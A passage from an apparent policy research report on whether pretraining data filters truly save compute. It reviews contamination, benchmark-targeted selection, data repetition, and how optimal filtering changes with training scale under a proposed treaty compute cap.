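BETR is designed to target benchmarks, but Nait Saada and colleagues found signs that ordinary quality classifiers also favor benchmark-like text. Stricter filtering usually raised accuracy on ARC-Easy but often made the model worse at predicting the classifier's set of good examples. When that set consisted of ARC-Easy questions, both measures improved, and accuracy was higher than with any other set. The other sets may therefore work partly because they lead the classifier to select text that resembles ARC-Easy.

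They also tested the common belief that developers filter the web only because they lack enough good text. They trained a classifier using OpenOrca, a collection of questions with AI-written answers, as the good examples, and used it to select the top 20 percent of a web corpus, which was enough text to train on without repetition. They then used that set as the good examples for a second classifier and kept only the top 1 percent of the web. A model trained on this second set reached 53.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50.1 percent for a model trained on the first.

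Their explanation is that the classifier in effect filters the good set too, favoring the part that is more like benchmark questions. To check this, they continued training a 1.3-billion-parameter model on the highest-scoring tenth of KnowledgePile, a collection of web text on specialist subjects. This improved the model's performance on ARC-Easy, while training on the same number of tokens from the whole collection did not.

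None of this proves that the filtered text is worse in general. To judge quality without benchmarks, Nait Saada and colleagues propose a property they call data-conditioning. Write L(A, B) for the loss on text B of a model trained on text A. A is better conditioned than B if

L(A, B) ≤ L(B, B)

In real training, training on A can prepare a model to predict B at least as well as training on B does, since messy text may be so hard to learn from that a model picks up the same patterns faster from clean text. With perfect training, A could at best tie with B, because nothing would prepare a model for B better than B itself.

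They first tried this on text they had damaged by scrambling the order of the tokens in some documents. Models trained on a less damaged corpus usually predicted a more damaged one better than models trained on the more damaged corpus did, except when the less damaged corpus had no scrambled documents at all. The pattern changed little between models of 125 million and 1.3 billion parameters, so small models may be enough for the test.

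Quality classifier scores produced no such order. When they divided web text into bands by score, models trained on the middle bands predicted the top 5 percent better than a model trained on the top 5 percent did. They conclude that the score reflects style and subject more than quality, and that this kind of filtering should count only as a way to match the tests. That goes a little too far, because a filter can be useful without preparing a model to predict spam, and a model that answers more science questions correctly has improved in some way. But the result undermines the assumption that a higher-scoring page is better training text for every purpose.

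The classifiers respond partly to superficial features. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than most web pages, and a classifier trained on them favored short pages until the researchers gave it equally short ordinary pages for comparison. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia raised FineWeb-Edu scores in all 26 subject areas they tested. Scores from two Nvidia classifiers rose more, from a mean of about 1.2 to 1.6. Nobody trained a model on the rewritten pages, so this experiment can't show whether a preference for encyclopedic style also raises benchmark scores.

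Which text counts as high quality also depends on the language and subject of the test. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (Seto, ter Hoeve et al., 2025) treats FineWeb-Edu as the high-quality corpus for tests in English and French, but as the lower-quality one for a Chinese exam, because it covers fewer of the exam's topics than a Chinese corpus curated in the same way. Models trained on the Chinese corpus did better on that exam than models trained on translated FineWeb-Edu.

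### Filters can concentrate leaked questions

A filter can also raise scores through contamination, if the crawl contains copies of the test questions and the filter keeps them while discarding most other pages. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, a report on a set of French and English models, measured how likely this is. They hid 35 questions from MMLU, GSM8K and GPQA (a test of graduate-level science), each with its answer, among 99,965 ordinary web pages. They then had four quality classifiers rank all 100,000 documents.

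The DCLM classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K question in its top 5 percent. Suppose one page in a million of a crawl contains a leaked question, and a filter keeps 5 percent of the pages, including every page with a leaked question. Then 20 pages in a million of the filtered text contain one, so leaked questions appear 20 times as often in training if the model is trained on the same number of pages as before.

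FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the questions high, but one that Godey and colleagues had trained on broader criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and usefulness to a general audience, did not. They suspect that DCLM's classifier ranked them high because many of the good examples it learned from consist of a short question, a direct answer and a brief explanation. The experiment is small, and its questions were separate, neatly formatted documents. Real leaks are often parts of messier pages, which a classifier might rank lower.

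Benchmark questions have leaked into training corpora. Godey and colleagues found the exact text of 24 percent of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo-2, which includes DCLM text, compared with 1 percent for its predecessor, OLMo-1. One educational website had published many of the electrical engineering questions with their answers. The count is crude because it misses reformatted copies and includes phrases like "Which of the following statements is true?" that could come from unrelated text.

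It is less clear how much these leaks raise scores. OLMo-2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on the MMLU questions found in its data than on the rest. But Godey and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on a different corpus, had the same gap, so the questions may be easier or appear more widely on the web. HellaSwag gives a better comparison, because many of its questions come from the how-to website WikiHow. Godey and colleagues found 19 percent of these in OLMo-2's data. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model scored 4.3 points higher on these leaked questions than on WikiHow questions overall, while the other models scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher. Even if leakage caused all 4.3 points, it would add less than one point to the score on the full test.

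*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) also gives reasons to doubt that leaks explain much of a filter's gain. It compared four corpora with about 303,000 questions from 12 benchmarks. For nine of them, fewer than 0.3 percent of the questions had a match. Matches for the other three, including MMLU, were most common in FineWeb-Edu, but they came from passages that the tests share with encyclopedic web pages, not from leaked answers. The filter under study kept its advantage over random selection even after the researchers removed the overlap from both the training text and the tests.

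### Practice with the form of the test

Models can also become better at taking a kind of test without having seen any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. The term covers any use of knowledge about the tests during training, such as mixing exercises with answers into the pretraining text or choosing a corpus by comparing benchmark scores. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but it makes comparisons between models misleading.

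"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" compared 56 models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, by whether they were trained before or after November 2023. At equal pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model (trained it a little further) on the same material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. Afterward the newer models led by only half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

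Changing the form of the questions had a similar effect. Researchers can show a model lettered options and ask for a letter, as MMLU normally does, or they can give it only the question and check which answer text it gives the highest probability. On ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead with the second method, but they led by 11 to 12 points when the same questions came with lettered options. On MMLU, their 7-point lead almost disappeared when the researchers removed the letters. Memorized questions can't easily explain this pattern, since the content stayed the same. The newer models had mostly become better at answering questions in multiple-choice format.

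Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also reproduced the gap deliberately by fine-tuning some older models and leaving identical copies alone. The fine-tuned models then led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Fine-tuning both groups again removed the lead. Across the whole set of models, the adjustment reduced the progress since November 2023 in the best score for a given amount of compute to about a sixth.

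This looks much less encouraging than Patel and Han's estimate that better data alone brought a twelvefold gain between 2019 and 2025. The two results are hard to compare, though. Patel and Han trained far smaller models and changed only the corpus, while the 56 models differ in many ways. The newer ones also tend to be smaller and trained on more tokens than is efficient, which should make them worse than older models at equal compute. If they match the older models anyway, something else about them must have improved.

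Comparing models after equal fine-tuning helps show whether a better data filter would save a developer much compute under a compute cap. Training a 7-billion-parameter model for three passes through 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions takes about 4 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of what it takes to train that model on 1.4 trillion tokens. If this fine-tuning is enough for a model to match one trained on better-filtered data, the filter has saved its developer almost no compute.

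### Four checks

A reviewer can rule out these explanations one at a time. Leaked questions come first, because they would distort the later comparisons.

To **decontaminate** the comparison, the reviewer searches both corpora for copies of the test questions, removes the documents that match, and has the developer retrain. The reviewer can also avoid retraining by dropping the matching questions from the tests instead. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, describes a scan against 208 benchmarks in which no type of training data had matches in more than 0.026 percent of its documents. The scan could not find paraphrased or translated questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a more thorough search, in which Nvidia's developers also looked for paraphrases and leaked answers in the data used after pretraining. They removed only 0.09 percent of the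 samples, but these matched 6 percent of the benchmark questions, so a tiny share of the data can affect a noticeable part of a test.

Decontamination doesn't remove text that merely resembles the tests. BETR's average score was 62.5 without decontamination and 62.3 with it. A reviewer also can't assume that developers have decontaminated their data. Godey and colleagues chose not to because they would be competing with models whose developers had not decontaminated thoroughly or had not disclosed their data.

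**One check is to score the models on tests that played no part in choosing the data.** Some of these tests should be written after the developer has finalized the corpus. This check catches selection for particular benchmarks, as the 39 other tests did for BETR. The tests should be of many kinds because a narrow set can also hide a real gain, which probably explains The Pile's low score in Patel and Han's comparison.

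The check can mislead when old and new tests share skills. Godey and colleagues deliberately trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mix that was 16 percent test questions, then evaluated it on four tests they had left out. On CareQA, a set of medical exam questions, it scored 56.3, compared with 39.4 for a version trained without the test questions. The other three scores changed by less than 2 points. The experiment doesn't show whether the model learned medicine or got better at exams, but a reviewer who relied on CareQA would have seen a large gain on a test left out of training.

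**A general gain should lower loss on unrelated text.** Practice with exam questions should help little here, because ordinary prose contains no answer options. The text should be recent and resemble neither the tests nor the examples of good text used to train the classifier. Several texts are needed, because Ardalani and colleagues found that the ranking of filters changes a great deal from one text to another. If the new corpus lowers the loss on news, fiction and technical manuals, its benefit is probably broad.

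A higher loss is harder to interpret, because a filter that discards advertisements will make a model worse at predicting advertisements, which is not a problem. Loss can also fail to reflect how well a model uses what it has learned, so it is useful to judge the text a model generates as well. Models trained on Godey and colleagues' own data selection lagged behind others on benchmarks, but a language model judge tended to rate their continuations of ordinary text above those of comparable models.

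**The reviewer can fine-tune both models on the same task examples**, using enough to remove any head start from familiarity with the test format, and then repeat the comparison on the untouched tests. This catches gains that came from practice with the format, which the other checks can miss. It can also hide a real gain if the examples happen to teach the same facts as the better corpus, so they should teach the model how to answer and contain as little as possible of what the tests cover.

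### An invented case

Suppose a developer announces a filter with a gain of 4 over the best public corpus, based on ten tests of two models trained with 10^21 FLOP each. The model trained on the public corpus scores 50, and the one trained on the new corpus scores 56. With the public corpus, scores rise by 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, so gaining 6 points would take 10^(6/10), or about 4, times as much compute.

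A reviewer applies the checks and gets these results:

| Comparison | Public corpus | New corpus | Points per tenfold compute | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's ten tests | 50.0 | 56.0 | 10 | 4.0 |
| The same tests after decontamination | 49.6 | 54.8 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Twenty untouched tests | 40.0 | 42.4 | 8 | 2.0 |
| The untouched tests after equal fine-tuning | 44.0 | 45.4 | 8 | 1.5 |

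The reviewer has to measure the fourth column again for each new set of tests and after fine-tuning. In this case, the largest drop comes from changing the tests. The developer had compared dozens of versions of the filter on the original ten tests and kept the best, so some of the advantage applied only to those tests. Leaked questions explain a smaller part of the total drop, and practice with multiple-choice questions explains the rest.

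A reviewer can also check the loss on unrelated text. Suppose the new corpus lowers loss by 1.6 on news, 1.5 on technical manuals and 1.3 on fiction, but only 0.9 on chat messages, which the filter mostly discards. These results fit a modest, fairly broad improvement. If loss had risen on all four, the reviewer would have reason to suspect that even the remaining gain of 1.5 was narrow.

The final figure is also uncertain. If the 1.4-point difference has a standard error of 0.4, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 1.9, which excludes the developer's figure of 4. A gain of 4 would cut the compute needed for a given capability by 75 percent, compared with 33 percent for a gain of 1.5. That difference could determine whether a clause that restricts only dramatic reductions applies.

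### When the target is a dangerous ability

A gain that disappears on untouched tests can still matter if the targeted ability is harmful. A reviewer can reasonably ignore such a gain when the filter only improves a model's guesses about everyday scenes. But a developer could replace BETR's benchmark examples with questions about making pathogens more transmissible or breaking into computer networks, and the method would then select text close to those questions.

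Targeted gains on a single ability can be very large. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.8 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, after training on 140 billion tokens that BETR selected for that test alone. A model of the same size trained on text selected by the DCLM classifier scored 35.7 with the same number of tokens and 43.4 with ten times as many.

The same model did worse on other tests than the DCLM model trained on the same amount of text, scoring 42.2 compared with 52.8 on MMLU and 50.4 compared with 57.0 on HellaSwag. It would have looked like a step backward on an average of many tests, but poor everyday common sense doesn't make a model safer if it answers dangerous questions well.

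Under MIRI's draft treaty, such a model could escape notice. The targeted run took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, below the monitoring threshold. The longer run it outperformed took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP and would have needed approval. The narrow version of Article VIII might not help either, because its exemption for specific applications could cover a filter for a dangerous specialty as well as one for medical diagnosis.

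The TriviaQA result carries over to other abilities only in part. Facts are easy to target because particular pages contain them. BETR's gains were much smaller on tests that depend on general command of language, such as Winogrande, where the factor was only 1.9. Planning a long attack or doing original research probably depends more on broad ability than on any set of pages. Targeting also requires that the crawl contain the relevant text. But these limits matter least for specialized knowledge, which is part of what makes some abilities dangerous.

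A reviewer who finds that a gain is narrow still has to ask which ability it targets. If that ability could be dangerous, the reviewer should test it directly and report the gain on it separately, because a 20-point rise on the only test of that ability would raise an average over 40 tests by just half a point.

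## Whether the gain lasts as training grows

A gain that passes every check at 10^21 FLOP could still shrink at 10^24, because a larger run needs more text and a strict filter leaves less of it. DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens, but a trillion-parameter model trained at the common ratio of 20 tokens per parameter needs 20 trillion. Its developer would have to train on DCLM-Baseline more than five times, loosen the filter or find other text. The choice depends on whether repeating good text improves the model more than adding new but mediocre text.

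### How good text wears out

Early evidence came from models that match images to captions. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) compared training on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on only the tenth whose captions fit their images closely enough to pass the filter behind LAION, a popular public dataset. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on filtered pairs scored 7.5 points higher on average over 18 tasks. The lead then shrank, and past about 450 million examples the unfiltered pool gave better results. By then the model trained on filtered pairs had seen each pair more than 30 times, compared with three or four times for the other model.

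The best cutoff moved the same way. With 32 million training examples, keeping the top 10 to 20 percent of pairs worked best and keeping the top 40 percent worked worst, but with 640 million the order reversed.

Goyal and colleagues model this with a curve for the error y after n examples:

y = a × n^b + d

Here d is the error that no amount of data removes, and b is negative, with values further from zero for more useful data. Under the paper's assumption that b halves with every τ repetitions, its value on pass k + 1 is b × (1/2)^(k/τ). Suppose τ = 5 and b starts at −0.2 for good text and −0.12 for mediocre text. By the fifth pass, b for the good text has shrunk to −0.115, so fresh mediocre text would help more.

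The numbers don't apply directly to language models. Developers commonly make 30 to 40 passes through the data when training image-caption models, but rarely more than three or four when training language models. Image-caption models also learn by comparing pairs, and a pool ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons, so the reversal might come later in a larger pool.

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's loss from its size and the number of training tokens. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) explains that researchers often account for repeated text by replacing the token count in this formula with a smaller number, the "effective data". How much repetition raises the loss also depends on the kind of text. In *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026), replacing fresh text with repeats at a fixed token budget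 raised the loss more noticeably for code, medical text and Wikipedia than for some other kinds.

### Ten passes through the best tenth

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, tested whether a strict filter still helps when the developer has to repeat the remaining data. DCLM-Baseline is the top tenth of the documents in RefinedWeb, so ten passes through it take about as much compute as one pass through RefinedWeb. The ten passes gave better models at every compute budget they tried. The largest model had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, or about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

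The result required a change to the training recipe. Weight decay is a setting that pulls a model's parameters toward zero during training, which makes it harder for the model to memorize individual documents. With the total fixed at 252 billion tokens, the largest model got these CORE scores on DCLM-Baseline:

| Passes through the text | Default weight decay | Best weight decay tested |
|---|---|---|
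| 1 | 55.0 | 55.0 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 |

Ten passes over the data lowered the score by 6.1 points with the old setting and by 2.7 with a better one. A developer who kept the old setting would conclude that strict filtering stops working at a much smaller scale than it actually does.

Better text tolerates no more repetition than worse text, but it starts from a higher level, so strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline takes longer to fall below unrepeated RefinedWeb. Fang and colleagues found that the number of passes this takes depends mainly on the ratio of tokens to parameters, and rises with it. They still expect that if compute is plentiful and text is very scarce, a few passes through RefinedWeb should eventually beat a great many through DCLM-Baseline. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) also reports that repetition lowers compute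 efficiency, but its models had at most 344 million parameters and its estimates depend on a curve fitted to six runs.

Some of the repetition is already in the corpus. The DCLM team removed duplicates within separate portions of the crawl, so more copies remain as the corpus grows. Near-duplicates made up 33 percent of a smaller version of DCLM-Baseline and 83 percent of one built from 20 times as many crawl files. Fang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on two samples of 138 billion tokens. One sample was random, and the other preserved the duplication of the full corpus. The model trained on the random sample had a CORE score of 44.4, compared with 34.1 for the other. The result supports Penedo and colleagues' warning that small random samples hide duplication.

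Developers can soften the trade-off by repeating better documents more often. When text was scarce, using up to five copies of the best documents and none of the worst raised the CORE score to 41.2, compared with 40.4 for treating all documents above a cutoff alike. In a small simulation of a 4.5-trillion-token run, a similar scheme used for *Olmo 3* beat a single cutoff at every level of repetition its developers tested. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a cruder version that makes several passes through the highest quality tiers and skips the large middle tier.

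### The best cutoff loosens with compute

Larger training runs can benefit from lighter filtering even when data isn't scarce. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the Apple paper on selecting text that resembles benchmark questions, compares keeping 3, 10, 30 and 100 percent of tokens, without repeating any text during training. In the Nemotron-CC pool, keeping 3 percent worked best below 10^21 FLOP, and 10 percent worked best around 10^22. According to the fitted curves, 30 percent is best beyond 10^23. The researchers suggest that small models need more selective data, while larger ones can learn from noisier but more varied text.

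They summarize the trend with a power law for the best retention rate F, in percent, as a function of compute C. For Nemotron-CC it is F = 4 × 10^-5 × C^0.25, and for DCLM's pool it is F = 6 × 10^-3 × C^0.14. The formulas give:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Nemotron-CC | DCLM's pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^22 | 13% | 7% |
| 10^24 | 40% | 14% |

The last row is an extrapolation, since the largest runs used to fit the curves took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The exponents are also rough because they are based on only four rates. Taken literally, the formulas imply that this kind of filtering stops helping at about 4 × 10^25 FLOP in one pool and 10^30 in the other. The paper warns that a power law may not fit as the rate approaches 100 percent. The two pools differ partly because Nemotron-CC has already been deduplicated more thoroughly and includes rephrased text, which probably leaves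 less for a filter to remove.

Nait Saada and colleagues studied how classifiers work and reached a compatible recommendation. They think filtering is mainly useful for removing bad text at scale, and that tiny selections of the best text are too uniform to train on.

A filter's advantage in benchmark points can also shrink as training grows. The Apple researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens from DCLM's pool. The models averaged 56.0 without a filter and 61.0 with the DCLM classifier. With ten times as many tokens, the lead fell to 1.5 points. About half of the original 5.0-point lead came from MMLU, on which the unfiltered model still scored close to chance.

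The decline is less certain when the gain is measured in compute. The unfiltered model gained 7.3 points from ten times as much training, so it would need about 4.8 times as much to make up the earlier 5.0-point gap. If scores kept rising at that pace, it would need 1.6 times as much to make up the later 1.5-point gap. But scores usually rise more slowly as training continues, so the later figure is probably higher than 1.6.

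Developers of recent open models already filter less strictly than DCLM did. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of how many of 20 quality tiers to keep. Because the final run would be much longer than the largest test, the developers kept the top nine tiers, or 45 percent of their web tokens, for broader coverage. For *K2-Horizon*, the developers scored 6.75 trillion web tokens with three classifiers and used the highest of the three ratings, so a page needed a high rating from only one classifier to be kept. The top tier alone held 980 billion tokens, about 15 percent of the total.

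### Training with no filter at all

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested the extreme case, in which compute is unlimited. They took random samples of raw Common Crawl text, from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and looked for the version of each sample that gives the lowest loss. This differs from measuring a compute-equivalent gain, because the text is fixed and the developer can use larger models and more passes for as long as they help. The models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters. The main measure was the average loss on three other corpora: C4, FineWeb-Edu and the synthetic Cosmopedia.

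On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with five filtered versions:

| Filter | What it removes | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with fewer than two uses of words like "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents with many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier does not recognize as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | Everything above, plus documents that fail similar rules | 13% |
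| DCLM-Baseline | Duplicates and low-scoring documents, after the RefinedWeb rules | 2.1% |

Raw text was the worst of the six versions at low compute but the best at the highest compute, where a 1-billion-parameter model trained on it reached the lowest loss in the comparison, 3.37. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on raw text than on any filtered version once they had trained long enough, and larger models reached that point earlier. The 15-million-parameter model showed no sign of ever doing better on raw text than on the versions with the four looser filters. Benchmark scores were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

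The test puts DCLM-Baseline at a disadvantage, because filtering left only about 14 million tokens from a sample of that size. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated it with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and the raw sample still did better when the model was large enough and trained for long enough. But few developers would train a billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, so this result is weak evidence about DCLM-Baseline in ordinary use.

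They then deliberately added junk to the raw sample, either random strings drawn from 10,000 made-up words of three to eight letters or additional web documents with their words shuffled. Both kinds hurt the smallest model. The damage from random strings shrank as models grew. With shuffled documents, the 330-million-parameter model did better than on the raw sample alone after about 11 billion training tokens, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as real text. In that case, the model was still improving when training stopped.

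Shuffled text can help because it still shows which words occur together. A model trained on "France", "capital" and "Paris" in any order can learn that they are related. The model did clearly worse only at predicting the first word of a document, where there is no earlier text to show whether the document is shuffled.

A simple mathematical model supports the idea that size makes the difference. Suppose a model with capacity r has to learn several tasks whose inputs are easy to tell apart. Apart from noise, its unavoidable error is the sum of σ_j² over all j greater than r, where σ_j measures the strength of the jth strongest independent pattern in the data. A model with enough capacity for all the patterns has no such error, so it can learn about spam without losing anything useful. A smaller model can't learn every pattern, so spam may displace something useful.

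Text that is wrong is more dangerous than text that is meaningless. Mohri and colleagues derive a condition for when a filter helps with a factual question. Let p be the share of relevant training text that supports the right answer. If the filter keeps a share r of that text and a share w of the text supporting wrong answers, it lowers the loss on the question by

−log(p + (1 − p) × w/r)

Filtering lowers the loss only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the wrong text (w) than of the right text (r). If the share of text that is right before filtering (p) is 0.9, with r = 0.8 and w = 0.2, the loss falls by 0.08, which is small because right answers already dominate. A very strict filter might keep 1 percent of the right text and 2 percent of the wrong text on an obscure subject, which would raise the loss by 0.1. In one check of how common false text is, a language model examined web documents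 related to MMLU questions in four subjects. Documents supporting the correct answer outnumbered those contradicting it by more than ten to one in each subject, though most documents did neither.

### The projection to 10^30 FLOP

As the sample grows, raw text needs much more training to overtake RefinedWeb. A 1-billion-parameter model reached this crossing point after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a 2-billion-token sample and ten passes through the 10-billion-token sample. An 80-million-parameter model reached it on the smallest sample but never on the largest, so a larger sample also requires a larger model before raw text gives better results.

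Mohri and colleagues extended this relationship to DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens under two alternative assumptions. The first is 600 training tokens per parameter, a ratio they take from DeepSeek V4, and the second is four passes through the pool. Under either assumption, raw text would overtake RefinedWeb near 10^30 FLOP. At the usual six FLOP per parameter per token, that is enough to train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for around 40 passes in the first case, or one with about 170 trillion parameters for four passes in the second. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

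The fitted lines are very straight, but they extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger. Some of the crossing points are themselves estimates, because the runs stopped before reaching them. In runs with more than 100 passes over the data, the loss sometimes began to rise again, so some crossings might never happen.

The projection also covers only RefinedWeb, a set of heuristic rules, and does not estimate the compute at which raw text would overtake text selected by the DCLM classifier. That could happen sooner, because the classifier keeps about a sixth as much text, so a developer using it would have to start repeating data earlier. But the developer would probably switch to a looser filter first and stop filtering much later, if at all.

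Mohri and colleagues list several other limitations. They tested only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and mixture-of-experts models may be less stable on poor data. They kept the data in the same proportions throughout training, gave no document extra weight and did no post-training. Small samples contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl, although they don't expect this to change the general conclusion. Synthetic text could delay the crossing by adding to the supply of good text. They expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

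### What a cap at 10^24 FLOP would change

A compute cap would create that bottleneck. The projected crossing point is a million times higher than the cap in MIRI's draft treaty. By the formulas the Apple researchers fitted, it would still be best to discard 60 to 86 percent of the text at the cap. A reviewer therefore can't expect the gain from filtering to fade on its own. The cap would keep developers at budgets where a good filter still saves compute, when they would otherwise move toward budgets where good text runs short and looser filters work better.

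The amount of text needed also depends on how the developer divides compute between parameters and tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model gets the most out of its training compute, roughly speaking. Developers often train smaller models on far more text, because a small model is cheaper to run afterward. This table shows how many tokens each approach needs and how many passes through DCLM-Baseline that would take:

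| Training compute (FLOP) | 20 tokens per parameter | Passes | 600 tokens per parameter | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 0.18 trillion | 0.05 | 1 trillion | 0.3 |
| 10^24 | 1.8 trillion | 0.5 | 10 trillion | 2.6 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 41 trillion | 11 | 224 trillion | 59 |

At the cap, even the developer of a small, heavily trained model would need fewer than three passes over the data, well under the ten that worked for Fang and colleagues. At the scale of today's largest runs, the same approach would take 59 passes.

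Training a small model for longer uses up good text faster, which favors a looser filter, but a small model also benefits from strict filtering for longer. When the Apple researchers fixed the model at 6.6 billion parameters and added tokens, the best share of the Nemotron-CC pool to keep rose only as D^0.13, where D is the number of training tokens. It moved from 3 to 10 percent, with no shift to 30 percent below 10^24 FLOP. But the researchers assumed unlimited text. At 10^24 FLOP, this model would train on about 25 trillion tokens, which is 40 passes over the 630 billion tokens in the top 10 percent of Nemotron-CC. A developer would therefore have to combine a looser cutoff with some repetition or use a larger pool.

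The size of the test models matters as much to a reviewer as the size of the reported gain. A filter that keeps 3 percent of the text may look excellent at 10^20 FLOP but be too strict at 10^24. The method could still be valuable, because a classifier that ranks pages well works at any cutoff. The developer should choose the cutoff again for the larger budget, and the reviewer should judge the gain that remains.

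### After post-training

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning. Either stage could erase or enlarge an advantage from better pretraining text.

In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), models that had seen varied reasoning examples during pretraining increased their lead after a strong round of fine-tuning, and the lead was largest in science. This seems to conflict with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' result that fine-tuning old and new models on the same task examples removed most of the difference between them. The results may differ because the models had different types of advantage. A short round of practice can teach a model the format of an exam, but it can't easily replace what the model learned from a large body of reasoning text. The amount of fine-tuning may matter too. *Theoretical Perspectives on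 Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (2026) cites evidence that a large fine-tuning set can erase the benefit of good pretraining data, and that some benefits appear only after post-training.

How much a model gains from reinforcement learning also depends on the pretraining text. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varied the share of hard problems in pretraining. Models improved substantially during reinforcement learning when that share was 20 to 50 percent, but improved little when pretraining contained no hard problems or only hard problems. In the mathematical experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), most of the improvement came from selecting among reasoning strategies already in the pretraining data, and no new strategies appeared. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) similarly reports that independent runs from one base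 model tend to fix the same problems, which are specific to that base model.

If that holds more widely, a filter that discards pages with unusual ways of solving problems could do harm that shows up only after reinforcement learning. A filter that keeps more of those pages could be more useful than its pretraining scores suggest.

These experiments mostly change how much reasoning or difficult material a model sees, which is a bigger change than replacing one web classifier with another. There is less evidence about ordinary filters. The Apple researchers did not check whether their gains persist after post-training, though they cite Li and colleagues' work on DCLM as a sign that such gains typically do. A developer who claims a large gain from a particular filter could test whether it lasts by giving the filtered model and the comparison model the same post-training and measuring again.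 The result would matter more under MIRI's draft than it does now, because the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training would make it harder for developers to compensate for weak pretraining text with long reinforcement learning.

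## Whether the gain is large enough to restrict

Filtering would probably still save compute under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but that alone doesn't justify restricting it. MIRI bases its argument for research limits on a threefold annual fall in compute needs, a figure that includes every kind of improvement. A reviewer needs to know how much of that fall comes from data, and how much data work alone could improve a model trained under the cap.

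### Where the threefold figure comes from

The estimate is from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and compared how well the models predicted a few standard texts, mostly from Wikipedia. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff is the number of parameters and D_eff the number of training tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. A later model counts as if it were larger and had trained on more text. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, the two growth rates together give the rate at which each FLOP became more useful. The best estimate was a doubling every 8.4 months, or about 2.7-fold a year, which people usually round to 3.

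The 95 percent interval ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 1.8- to 6.3-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, the paper's first author, lists a much wider interval of 1.5 to 64, from updated data. Better methods and larger budgets arrived together, so the formula cannot easily separate their effects. The formula also assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given date, which Ho now calls clearly false.

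The formula can't isolate the effect of better data either, because cleaner text and a better ability to learn from text both raise D_eff. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the two apart.

### Gains that depend on growing compute

Some of the threefold rate may reflect growing budgets rather than a steady supply of new methods. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by comparing transformers with LSTMs, an earlier network design. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, and 1/29 of it to reach a lower loss.

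They extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and added the other changes they had examined. The total gain since 2012 came to 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of it came from the transformer and the discovery that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Both changes give larger gains at larger compute budgets. At small budgets, all the known improvements together produced a gain of less than 100-fold.

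The extrapolation is long because the largest models had 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25 percent in either direction, the total changed to 485 or 35,860. Most other estimates assume that a gain is the same at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates progress from benchmark scores, makes this assumption because it lacks the data to test it.

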